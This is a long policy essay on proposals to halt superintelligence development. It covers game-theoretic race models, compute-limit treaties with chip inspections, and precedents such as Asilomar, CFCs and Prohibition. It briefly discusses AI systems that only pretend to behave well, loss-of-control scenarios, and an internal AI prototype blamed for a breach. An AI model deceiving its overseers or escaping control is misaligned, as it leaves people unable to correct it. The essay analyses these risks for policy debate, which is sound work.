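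Restrictions can also leave defenders without the tools they need. During the July breach, Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had to use Chinese ones instead, according to Platformer. Frustrated by this, the chipmaker Nvidia and more than 40 other companies and organisations formed an alliance for open security tools. Nvidia profits when more people run AI models, but Hugging Face did have trouble getting the tools it needed.

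Narayanan and Kapoor oppose alarm but not the awareness approach. They support AI literacy, transparency from developers, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, which they think are useful whatever AI turns out to be. They are much more worried about inequality, surveillance and the decline of the free press than about an AI takeover. They admit that the two sets of dangers can call for opposite policies, because open models spread power more widely but might make a superintelligence impossible to control. They recommend promoting open models cautiously and being ready to change course.

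### What they said after Mythos

They published their fullest statement of 2026 in May, a month after Anthropic disclosed what Claude Mythos could do and two months before the Hugging Face breach. They were responding to a journalist, Thompson (2026), who agreed with them in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was affecting jobs slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary regulation.

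In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". The risk then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. Security researchers have for years had free tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match, and these have mostly helped defenders. But Kapoor and Narayanan expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

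They treat three features of a government measure as signs that it needs stronger justification:

- it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened;
- it burdens companies for what other people might do with their products;
- it bypasses the normal process of making law.

A ban on superintelligence would have the first feature and arguably the second, but it would lack the third if Congress passed it. Kapoor and Narayanan regard testing models before release as a fairly mild measure, because it could give defenders time to prepare. They accept that limiting access to the most capable models might help briefly, but they think freely downloadable models are only months behind. They warn against going further by recalling that the American government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer who released some. Courts and later administrations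 undid those controls, and encryption now protects online banking.

They also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, which requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. They describe the American government as poor at all of this. That is a serious weakness in a policy meant to replace restraint, but supporters of a ban have a similar problem because they would need the same government to create and run a new regulator.

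### How the forecasts have held

So far the forecast about jobs has been fairly accurate. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in May, American unemployment was below 5%, economic growth was about average, and employment and wages were rising even in some occupations that seemed vulnerable to AI. They would also resist changing their minds over any single advance. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) found it strange that disappointment with one OpenAI model, GPT-5, had won them converts, and asked how good those people's evidence could have been.

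AI's progress in mathematics is harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. A journalist who began reporting on it for Quanta Magazine in late 2025 expected AI to have a few niche uses, but concluded within months that fundamental change was coming. The scale of that change was clearer still by the end of summer 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that mathematicians need no regulator's approval or redesigned factory, and can check a proof without risking anyone's safety. But they had predicted that AI would far outstrip people in relatively few real-world intellectual tasks, and research mathematics is an important one to concede.

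They can point to continuing problems with reliability. In February they helped write a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). But an unreliable agent can still be dangerous, and the July breach contradicts one of their central claims, that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it. OpenAI reported that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype it never intended to release, so slow adoption by customers offered no protection. The limited damage does fit their expectation that ordinary security can contain many failures.

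### Harm that nobody could undo

Neither Castro nor Hammer explains what society should do if a failure were permanent. Castro considers the worst risks speculative and wants to work on safety as AI development continues, which assumes that developers can correct their mistakes.

Narayanan and Kapoor take the possibility more seriously, but they too call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a "speculative risk", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements settled the question. They argue that a company would not trust an AI system with important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones. They regard a system that only pretends to behave well as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle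 partly by examining the system's internal workings.

Supporters of restraint reply that a risk can be speculative in this sense and still be large. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind the "AI 2027" scenario, rejects setting such risks aside. It also rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without aligning it. Astronomers could measure the asteroid safely from a distance, but the decisive observation of a superintelligence may require building one. Supporters of a pause also argue that if research can settle whether the danger is real, that is a reason to wait for the answer.

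Narayanan and Kapoor have two main answers. They think nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe or measuring the benefits society would give up to avoid it, so they would not trust a calculation of whether waiting is worthwhile. They also think a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. The second answer is stronger against licences for ordinary software than against a limit on the few companies training the largest models, whose experiments could endanger people who never agreed to them. Resilience would help after most of the failures Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, but only if society can still recover.

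## Can a halt on AI development be enforced?

Even someone who accepts the case for a halt may think it useless, because a country that stops alone does not stop its rivals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, as warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute cited Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba, who had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A country that stopped would also hurt its own economy. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI.

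Many supporters of a halt accept that developers elsewhere would catch up if only some countries stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If both countries stopped but others continued, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to be global, while many opponents see the same problem as a reason to think a halt is hopeless.

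### When a mutual halt can hold

A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Two equally advanced countries each decide whether to build superintelligence. If it stays under control, it is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 0 to the other. If neither builds it, life goes on much as now, which is worth 60 to each. If it escapes control, the outcome is worth −100 to both, because losing control is worse than living under a rival's dominance.

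When both countries build, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. The chance of losing control is 1.5 times as high as when only one builds, because countries in a race take less care. All these numbers are illustrative.

| Chance of losing control if one country builds | Neither builds (value to each) | One builds (value to the builder) | One builds (value to the other) | Both build (value to each) |
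|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 10% | 60 | 80 | −10 | 27.5 |
| 30% | 60 | 40 | −30 | −17.5 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 | −50 | −62.5 |

At a 10% chance, a country whose rival halts gets 80 by building and 60 by halting. If the rival builds, the country gets 27.5 by building and −10 by halting. Building is better either way, so both countries build and get 27.5 each, although they would each get 60 if both halted. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt would not last, because each side would gain by breaking it.

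That changes once the chance of losing control passes 20%. At 30%, a country whose rival halts gets only 40 by building, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the rival builds, building is still better, at −17.5 against −30 for halting. Either both countries halt or both build, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 40%, halting is better whatever the rival does.

When the chance of losing control is between 20% and 40%, whether a country should halt depends on how sure it is that its rival is halting too. At a 30% chance, halting is the better bet if the country is at least 38% sure. At 25% it has to be 65% sure, and at 22% about 85% sure. Inspections matter most to governments that think the danger is only just large enough to justify stopping.

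The most debatable number is the 60 for a world without superintelligence. Someone who expects superintelligence to cure most diseases might put it at 20, and then a mutual halt holds only if the chance of disaster is above 40%. Both governments also have to believe in the danger. If one puts that chance at 5%, it will build regardless, and a rival that puts it at 30% will do better by building as well. Warnings can therefore directly help bring about a halt, but only if they persuade leaders in both countries.

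### What the May 2026 model adds

Roussel and colleagues find a similar pattern using a different method. They fix the chance of catastrophe at 15% for a country that races and zero for one that pauses, and ask how bad a loss of control would have to be relative to the value of winning safely. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they admit are very uncertain.

For two equally capable rivals in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give two thresholds. A mutual pause can hold once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the benefit of a safe win. At about 8.9 times, pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does. The range between these thresholds is the "world of Trust", where each country would pause if it could count on the other to do the same. If the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that winning brings only 70% of the advantage, the thresholds fall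 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about the technology also lowers them, because a country is less confident that it would win by racing.

Their model also covers unequal rivals, which the table above leaves out. Suppose the leader would win 80% of the time if both countries behaved alike. Under the same formulas, a mutual pause then requires a loss of control to be about 3.1 times as bad as a safe win is good, nearly double the figure for equals. The leader would be willing to pause at a much lower ratio, but the country behind has more to gain by cutting corners while the leader is being careful. This weakens the hope that the United States could pause from a position of strength, since its lead would make China less inclined to join.

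The word "pause" is misleading here because, in the equations, when both countries pause, one still wins and gets superintelligence safely. That is closer to slow and careful development than to the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence, under which nobody would win until the conditions were met. Modeling a real halt would require deciding how much each government values the world as it is.

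They argue that governments have come to see the danger as greater since 2023, citing open letters, opinion polls and the international summits on AI safety. This evidence shows growing concern, but not that any government would consider losing control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Two of the seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition. They are still right on the basic point that self-interest alone does not always favour racing, and critics who think it does are assuming that the danger is fairly low.

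### Inspecting the computers

A draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would set up a coalition led by an Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body would run the inspections. The restrictions on training would depend on the number of arithmetic operations used.

- Above 10²⁴ operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), nobody may train a model.
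- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to hand over its code and data for review and use only approved methods. Inspectors from both the United States and China have to be on site and give written approval.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without asking.

The upper limit is strict. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about three times as much computation to train as the limit allows. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations. Scher and colleagues set the limit below what the most advanced models use because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they expected methods to improve before any treaty took effect.

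To enforce this, the coalition would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much. Sixteen such chips would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so cheating with small undeclared clusters would be slow. Countries would update their registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips.

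Inspectors would then monitor the declared chips. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of a data centre's declared work to see whether the results matched. Training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one, at least with the methods of 2025. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between the chips, which would let chatbots keep answering questions but make large training runs impractical. If inspectors could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

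The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites, at most 20 a year in any one country, with access within 24 hours. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The inspected country would also have a say in choosing the team. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Those measures might reveal a violation, but they wouldn't give inspectors a right to enter the site.

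### Limits on research, and states that refuse

The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research on better AI chips and on ways to train a model across many small sites. Researchers could still use AI in areas such as medicine and materials science. To check compliance, officials from the two powers would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor.

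Keeping a list of scientists and monitoring their jobs is the most intrusive part of the plan, and the authors acknowledge that a government could misuse it. They answer that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom more. That argument will persuade only people who already think superintelligence is coming.

Members would not sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that stayed out of the agreement. If one of those countries tried to build superintelligence, members would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A country could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first.

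The threat of air strikes might deter a small country with a few data centres. It is much less credible against the United States or China, since either could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Among the great powers, a treaty to halt AI development would last only while each believed that the halt served its own interests. Inspections would help by showing each that the others were complying.

### Why chips are easier to watch than research

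AI chips are physical objects that come from very few places. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine essential to producing them. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity and land. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips, and expect finding one with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult.

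Their limit of 16 is therefore well below what they think anyone could reliably detect. At the speeds they assume, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days. A training run a hundred times larger would take the same cluster more than three years, so a cheat could break the treaty long before catching up with the largest developers.

That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. If that continued for five years, a developer who stayed just under 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would now take 243 times as much compute. To keep capabilities where they are, the coalition would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹, below the level at which the draft starts to require any monitoring. At the same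 rate, after four years the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would need about two weeks to match the larger model that now takes it three years to train.

Average rates of algorithmic progress may also hide sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven on its own. Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on compute cannot last without a limit on research. But a few people with ordinary computers might find a better algorithm, and satellites would not detect their work. Once they published the algorithm, every hidden cluster would become more powerful.

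Research is also changing in a way the draft did not allow for. In August 2025, the draft could still say that running existing models did not obviously advance the creation of superintelligence. Now that AI helps to build its successors, a data centre that trains no models may still be doing work the treaty would forbid. Inspectors would have to know what the models were working on, which is harder to check and would expose far more of a company's secrets. It would help a little that research by AI agents needs many chips, so if agents take over more of it, more of it will happen in places that inspectors can find.

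### A pause button in the chips

A related proposal relies more heavily on the hardware. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want what they call a Compute Pause Button. One of them is Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI. Their system has three parts:

- chips that stop at a set amount of computation, or work only under licence;
- a global register that follows each chip from factory to user, with identity checks on buyers;
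- export controls and limits on how many chips manufacturers may produce.

They compare enforcement to collecting tax. An employer withholds tax from wages before the worker can spend the money, and auditors check the accounts later. Similarly, a chip would block most forbidden training automatically, and inspectors would look for whatever got through. Their example ceiling, 10²⁵ operations, is ten times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

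Such chips could make a halt quicker to impose and less dependent on foreign inspectors. But Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that some of these mechanisms are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop good mechanisms that could withstand a state trying to cheat in secret. Manufacturers would then have to build them into new chips or add them to old ones, so a halt that began soon would depend on inspectors in data centres.

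More efficient algorithms are also a problem for the pause button. Al Ramiah and colleagues would let a panel of experts lower the compute ceiling whenever a model matched an earlier one's test results with less compute. By then, someone would already have trained the more efficient model and might have published the method.

### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at two summits this autumn, but their written commitments do not limit its development. When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then published matching commitments. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an "AI Dialogue" on risks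 and benefits, due to meet in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The American version, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the same talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name does not show that the talks are about superintelligence. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

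Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had talked about superintelligence but did not define it. Just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China. Those limits may slow Chinese developers now, but they also give China more reason to make its own chips, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track.

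The most specific claim came a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the agreement, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026). Even a written version would govern how armies use AI without restricting what companies train.

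Still, this is similar to how Scher and colleagues imagine a treaty beginning. Their early steps include a hotline between the two governments, and in the first stage of their plan the leaders jointly renounce certain uses of AI. The September channel could become that hotline. In the later stages, each country lets the other's inspectors into its data centres, which would require far more trust than either has shown. The Sanders-Casar bill would only make such agreements an aim of American diplomacy.

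### The antitrust suit

Companies in the same country face a similar dilemma, and in America a private agreement to escape it may be illegal. Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, since customers usually pay more for less as a result. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

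Statements by several executives that the industry should slow down fall short of an agreement to do so. A company may also slow down by itself for its own reasons. But a promise by each company to wait if the others do, which would make a slowdown work, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Even a weak lawsuit could make company lawyers reluctant to allow discussions with rivals about such a promise.

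Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a US Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, found that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might make it safer for companies to share information about dangerous behaviour in models, but it would give less protection to a promise to delay products. Congress could remove most of the antitrust problem by ordering every company to wait, because a company that obeys a law has not conspired with its competitors.

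### What would settle the question

People are mostly arguing about inspections that nobody has tried. Scher and colleagues describe research on verifying AI agreements as "nascent" and want governments to fund pilot projects. A useful trial would have to involve rivals, because a friendly host has little reason to hide anything.

The United States and China could each open one data centre to the other's inspectors for a few months. On some days the host would secretly run a forbidden training job, and the inspectors would try to identify those days. They would record how many jobs they caught, how often they raised a false alarm and how many of the host's commercial or military secrets they learned. Each country could also hide clusters of different sizes for the other's intelligence services to find, which would show whether 1,000 chips can stay hidden.

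The more likely a government thinks a loss of control is, the less reliable it would need inspectors to be. In the payoff example, a government that puts the chance at 30% could accept inspectors who miss a good deal, but one that puts it at 22% would want them to miss very little. If inspectors failed even in a data centre they knew about, this kind of treaty would be unenforceable for now, and supporters of a halt would have to argue for switching the chips off altogether.

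A successful trial would be less conclusive than a failed one, because it would not show whether someone in an ordinary office was working on a better algorithm. If inspectors can find the chips but not the research, a mutual halt might hold for several years, but probably not for the decades Scher and colleagues think may be needed.

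## How bans and moratoria on earlier technologies worked out

Nobody has tried an international halt on AI, so supporters and sceptics of one both argue from other technologies. The 2023 pause letter cited human cloning, heritable gene editing and gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more dangerous) as technologies society had already paused. Sceptics can point to alcohol Prohibition. The cases differ in what people had to give up, who obeyed and whether use of the technology fell.

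### Two pauses in biology laboratories

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* about recombinant DNA, a technique that joins genetic material from different organisms. They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and the other would combine bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones. Other recombinant work could continue.

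The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder, turned the agreement into rules for its grant holders in 1976. Social scientists have since criticised the Asilomar meeting for leaving out the public.

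No breach of the recombinant DNA pause has come to light. But it was easy to comply with, because few laboratories had the technique, the wait was short and the scientists who wanted to do the experiments had asked for the pause themselves. The rules that followed were harder to keep once a valuable product was in sight. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work. Bacteria were producing human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it a few years later. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists will wait a few months while they write safety rules, but it never required them to give up a technology they wanted.

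Gain-of-function research led to a longer pause. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary halt of 60 days, which they extended to a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The funding pause interrupted 21 projects, but the NIH later let about ten continue. The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such work.

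The pause covered only federal funding. Officials asked privately funded researchers to stop too, but had no power to make them. Scientists have argued ever since about which experiments the definition covered, including NIH-funded work on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan. The question was still unsettled in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new pause. The three-year pause produced a review process but didn't settle which experiments were too dangerous to do.

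### Cloning and gene-edited babies

The restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. After scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. Dozens of countries outlawed the practice, though the United States never passed a federal ban. No one is known to have produced a cloned baby. A religious sect claimed in 2002 that it had, but offered no evidence.

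At first, cloning a person may have been too difficult, since Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts. That explanation became weaker after researchers made cloned human embryos for stem cells in 2013 and a Chinese laboratory cloned monkeys by Dolly's method in 2018. Laws and the threat of professional disgrace probably deter people, but so does the lack of a reason to do it. Nearly everyone who wants a child can use IVF, donors or adoption, and the risk of a dead or damaged baby would put off most of the rest.

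Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants can inherit. At a 2015 summit, scientists said it would be irresponsible to try this in a pregnancy until they had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. The Statement on Superintelligence sets much the same two conditions. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Chinese guidelines already forbade what he did but set no criminal penalty, so a court convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sent him to prison for three years.

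Several American scientists had known of He Jiankui's plans, and some tried to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm. This shows the risk of relying on colleagues to report violations. The norm still survived. Scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, China tightened its criminal law, and there were no other confirmed births of gene-edited babies through 2025. Demand has been weak because most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead. That may be changing, since at least two American start-ups announced plans in 2025 to research embryo editing.

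### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Between October 1998 and May 2004 the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. A group of member states refused to vote for approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing. People call this a de facto moratorium because no law banned the crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then the EU had passed its labelling laws and started approving imports again.

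Planting of modified crops in Europe never recovered. European farmers grow only one commercially, an insect-resistant maize that the EU approved before the moratorium, and most of it is in Spain. At its peak in 2013 it covered about 150,000 hectares, less than 0.1% of the land planted with modified crops worldwide. The EU approved a modified potato in 2010, but its maker, BASF, gave up on the European market two years later. Since 2015 EU countries have been able to opt out of growing modified crops, and more than half have done so.

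It is hard to say how much of this the moratorium caused. Shoppers were already hostile, and supermarkets had begun to remove modified ingredients from their own brands. But the moratorium gave opponents time to write rules that made planting unattractive after it ended. A temporary halt may therefore have permanent effects that its supporters did not openly ask for. The moratorium also moved some of the activity elsewhere. Europe still imports tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, most of it genetically modified.

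### The treaty that worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best precedent for a global ban. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans. Governments first agreed to halve CFC production over about a decade. As the science became clearer, they agreed to end it completely, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poor ones. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances the treaty covers.

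Several things made the Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs possible. A few chemical companies made CFCs, and DuPont alone accounted for about a quarter of world output. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for the change. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after a Chinese crackdown.

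Substitutes for CFCs also mattered, but some were not ready when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. DuPont had cut back its search for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it as a treaty approached. The prospect of a ban therefore helped produce the substitutes that contributed to its success. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence could similarly hope that the prospect of one would lead investors to move their money into specialised AI for medicine or engineering.

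### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933. Drinking remained legal, doctors could prescribe whisky, and households could make fermented fruit juice. The federal government began with roughly 1,500 agents to enforce the ban nationwide.

Nobody recorded illegal alcohol sales during Prohibition, so in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991) the economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used deaths from cirrhosis and alcoholism, arrests for drunkenness, and hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis to estimate how much people drank. They found that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then rose to 60 or 70% within several years. It stayed at about that level just after repeal and took roughly another decade to recover fully.

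On these estimates, Prohibition reduced drinking, contrary to the common view that it had no effect. But the ban lost about half of its initial effect while it was still in force, as smugglers and bootleggers built up their supply. Drinking did not jump in 1933, when Prohibition ended. This may be because the law was barely restraining anyone by then, because the Depression had left people with less to spend, or because habits were slow to return. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the indicators are indirect and police may have changed how readily they arrested drunks.

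Prohibition also caused harms that consumption figures don't measure, including organised crime, police corruption and poisonous liquor. Voters ended it by constitutional amendment, which shows how much a ban depends on continued public support.

### Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s

The most recent large experiment is an Australian law that, since 10 December 2025, has required social media platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Children can still view whatever a platform shows without a login, and neither they nor their parents face a penalty.

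The official evaluation, the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026), surveyed the same 803 children aged 10 to 15, and their parents, shortly before the ban and again about three months into it.

| Survey answer | Before the ban | After three months |
|---|---|---|
| Child has an account on a restricted platform | 52.4% | 42.1% |
| Child used a restricted platform in the past four weeks | 85.9% | 81.5% |
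| Child says most children their age use social media | 85.1% | 74.0% |
| Parent did not know that their child had used social media | 23.3% | 33.3% |

Account ownership fell by about a fifth, but use fell by only about a twentieth. Most children who kept an account did not need a sophisticated workaround. Half said that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said that it had guessed their age wrongly. About 37% had listed their age as 16 or over. Some activity also moved to services the regulator had not listed as restricted, and use of Pinterest rose from 16.6% to 21.8%. A growing share of parents were unaware of their child's use, which is a drawback of a ban that drives children to hide what they do.

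An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found even less change. It followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15% and 19% had used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone else's, according to the University of Newcastle's *Australia's social media age restrictions show limited early impact, new research finds* (2026). The researchers found no clear difference in social media use between teenagers just under 16 and those just over it. But they had designed the study to detect a drop of 45 percentage points in daily use at the age limit, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Daily use fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, but rose among the over-16s.

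Later results of Australia's social media ban are mixed. 柳 (2026), in *社媒禁令1年了，澳大利亚孩子放下手机了吗？*, a report for the Chinese news site Guancha, describes a University of Chicago study in which about a quarter of underage users complied in the first months but only 6% by the middle of 2026. Compliance probably fell because teenagers who left found their friends still online. AI companies say they would face the same problem if they slowed down alone.

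The government responded by pressing the companies harder. The regulator had been investigating five platforms since March, according to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026). In June, ministers announced that they would double the maximum fine to A$99 million. By the end of November, Meta had removed 1,536,000 accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026), more than twice its total at the end of June. Communications Minister Anika Wells said in Reuters' *Australia says strong-arming social media firms is starting to work* (2026) that tougher penalties were making the platforms lock out more teenagers.

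Counts of removed accounts are a poor measure of success. Platforms deactivated more than 4.7 million accounts in the first days of Australia's ban, but the country has only about two million children aged 10 to 15. Many of those accounts must have been duplicates or dormant, and a child who loses an account can open another. Surveys from the second half of 2026 will be a better test of whether the pressure on platforms reduced children's use.

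Australia's social media ban for children could still fail in court. The country's High Court heard two constitutional challenges in November, one from a digital rights group and one from the forum Reddit, according to ABC News' *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children* (2026). Meanwhile, *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16* (Smalley, 2026) reports that dozens of countries and the EU have adopted similar bans or are working on them.

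### Which conditions go with success

Five conditions might explain why some of these restraints worked better than others: good substitutes, few producers, easy detection, weak commercial demand, and support from the people who would make or develop the technology. The scores below are rough judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several.

| Case | Good substitutes | Few producers | Easy detection | Weak demand | Practitioners in favour | Result |
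|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Held for seven months, then ended as planned |
| Human cloning | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | One known violator, three children |
| Modified crops in the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Planting stayed tiny, imports continued |
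| Gain-of-function funding | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Divided | Held for three years, with exemptions |
| CFCs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Eventually | Almost eliminated |
| Alcohol | No | No | No | No | No | Drinking fell, then partly recovered |
| Social media for under-16s | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | Small fall in use so far |
| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Partly | Yes, for now | Partly | No | Divided | |

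No single condition is enough to make a ban work. Australia has only a few large platforms to regulate under its social media ban for children, but it relies on those companies to identify underage users, and they lose users when they do. A ban can also last without practitioners' support. Plant scientists and seed companies mostly opposed Europe's moratorium on genetically modified crops, but it lasted because officials could refuse approvals and test crops for modified genes.

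Demand for a banned product matters less when a substitute can satisfy it. Demand for refrigerators in 1987 was as strong as demand for beer in 1920, but a refrigerator with a different coolant keeps food just as cold. Where demand was strong and substitutes were poor, as with alcohol and social media, many people evaded the ban.

The restraints that lasted seem to have done so in two ways. Hardly anyone capable of cloning wanted to do it, so governments needed little inspection. Many people wanted CFCs, but they had an alternative and governments could catch cheats.

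### What a list of successes leaves out

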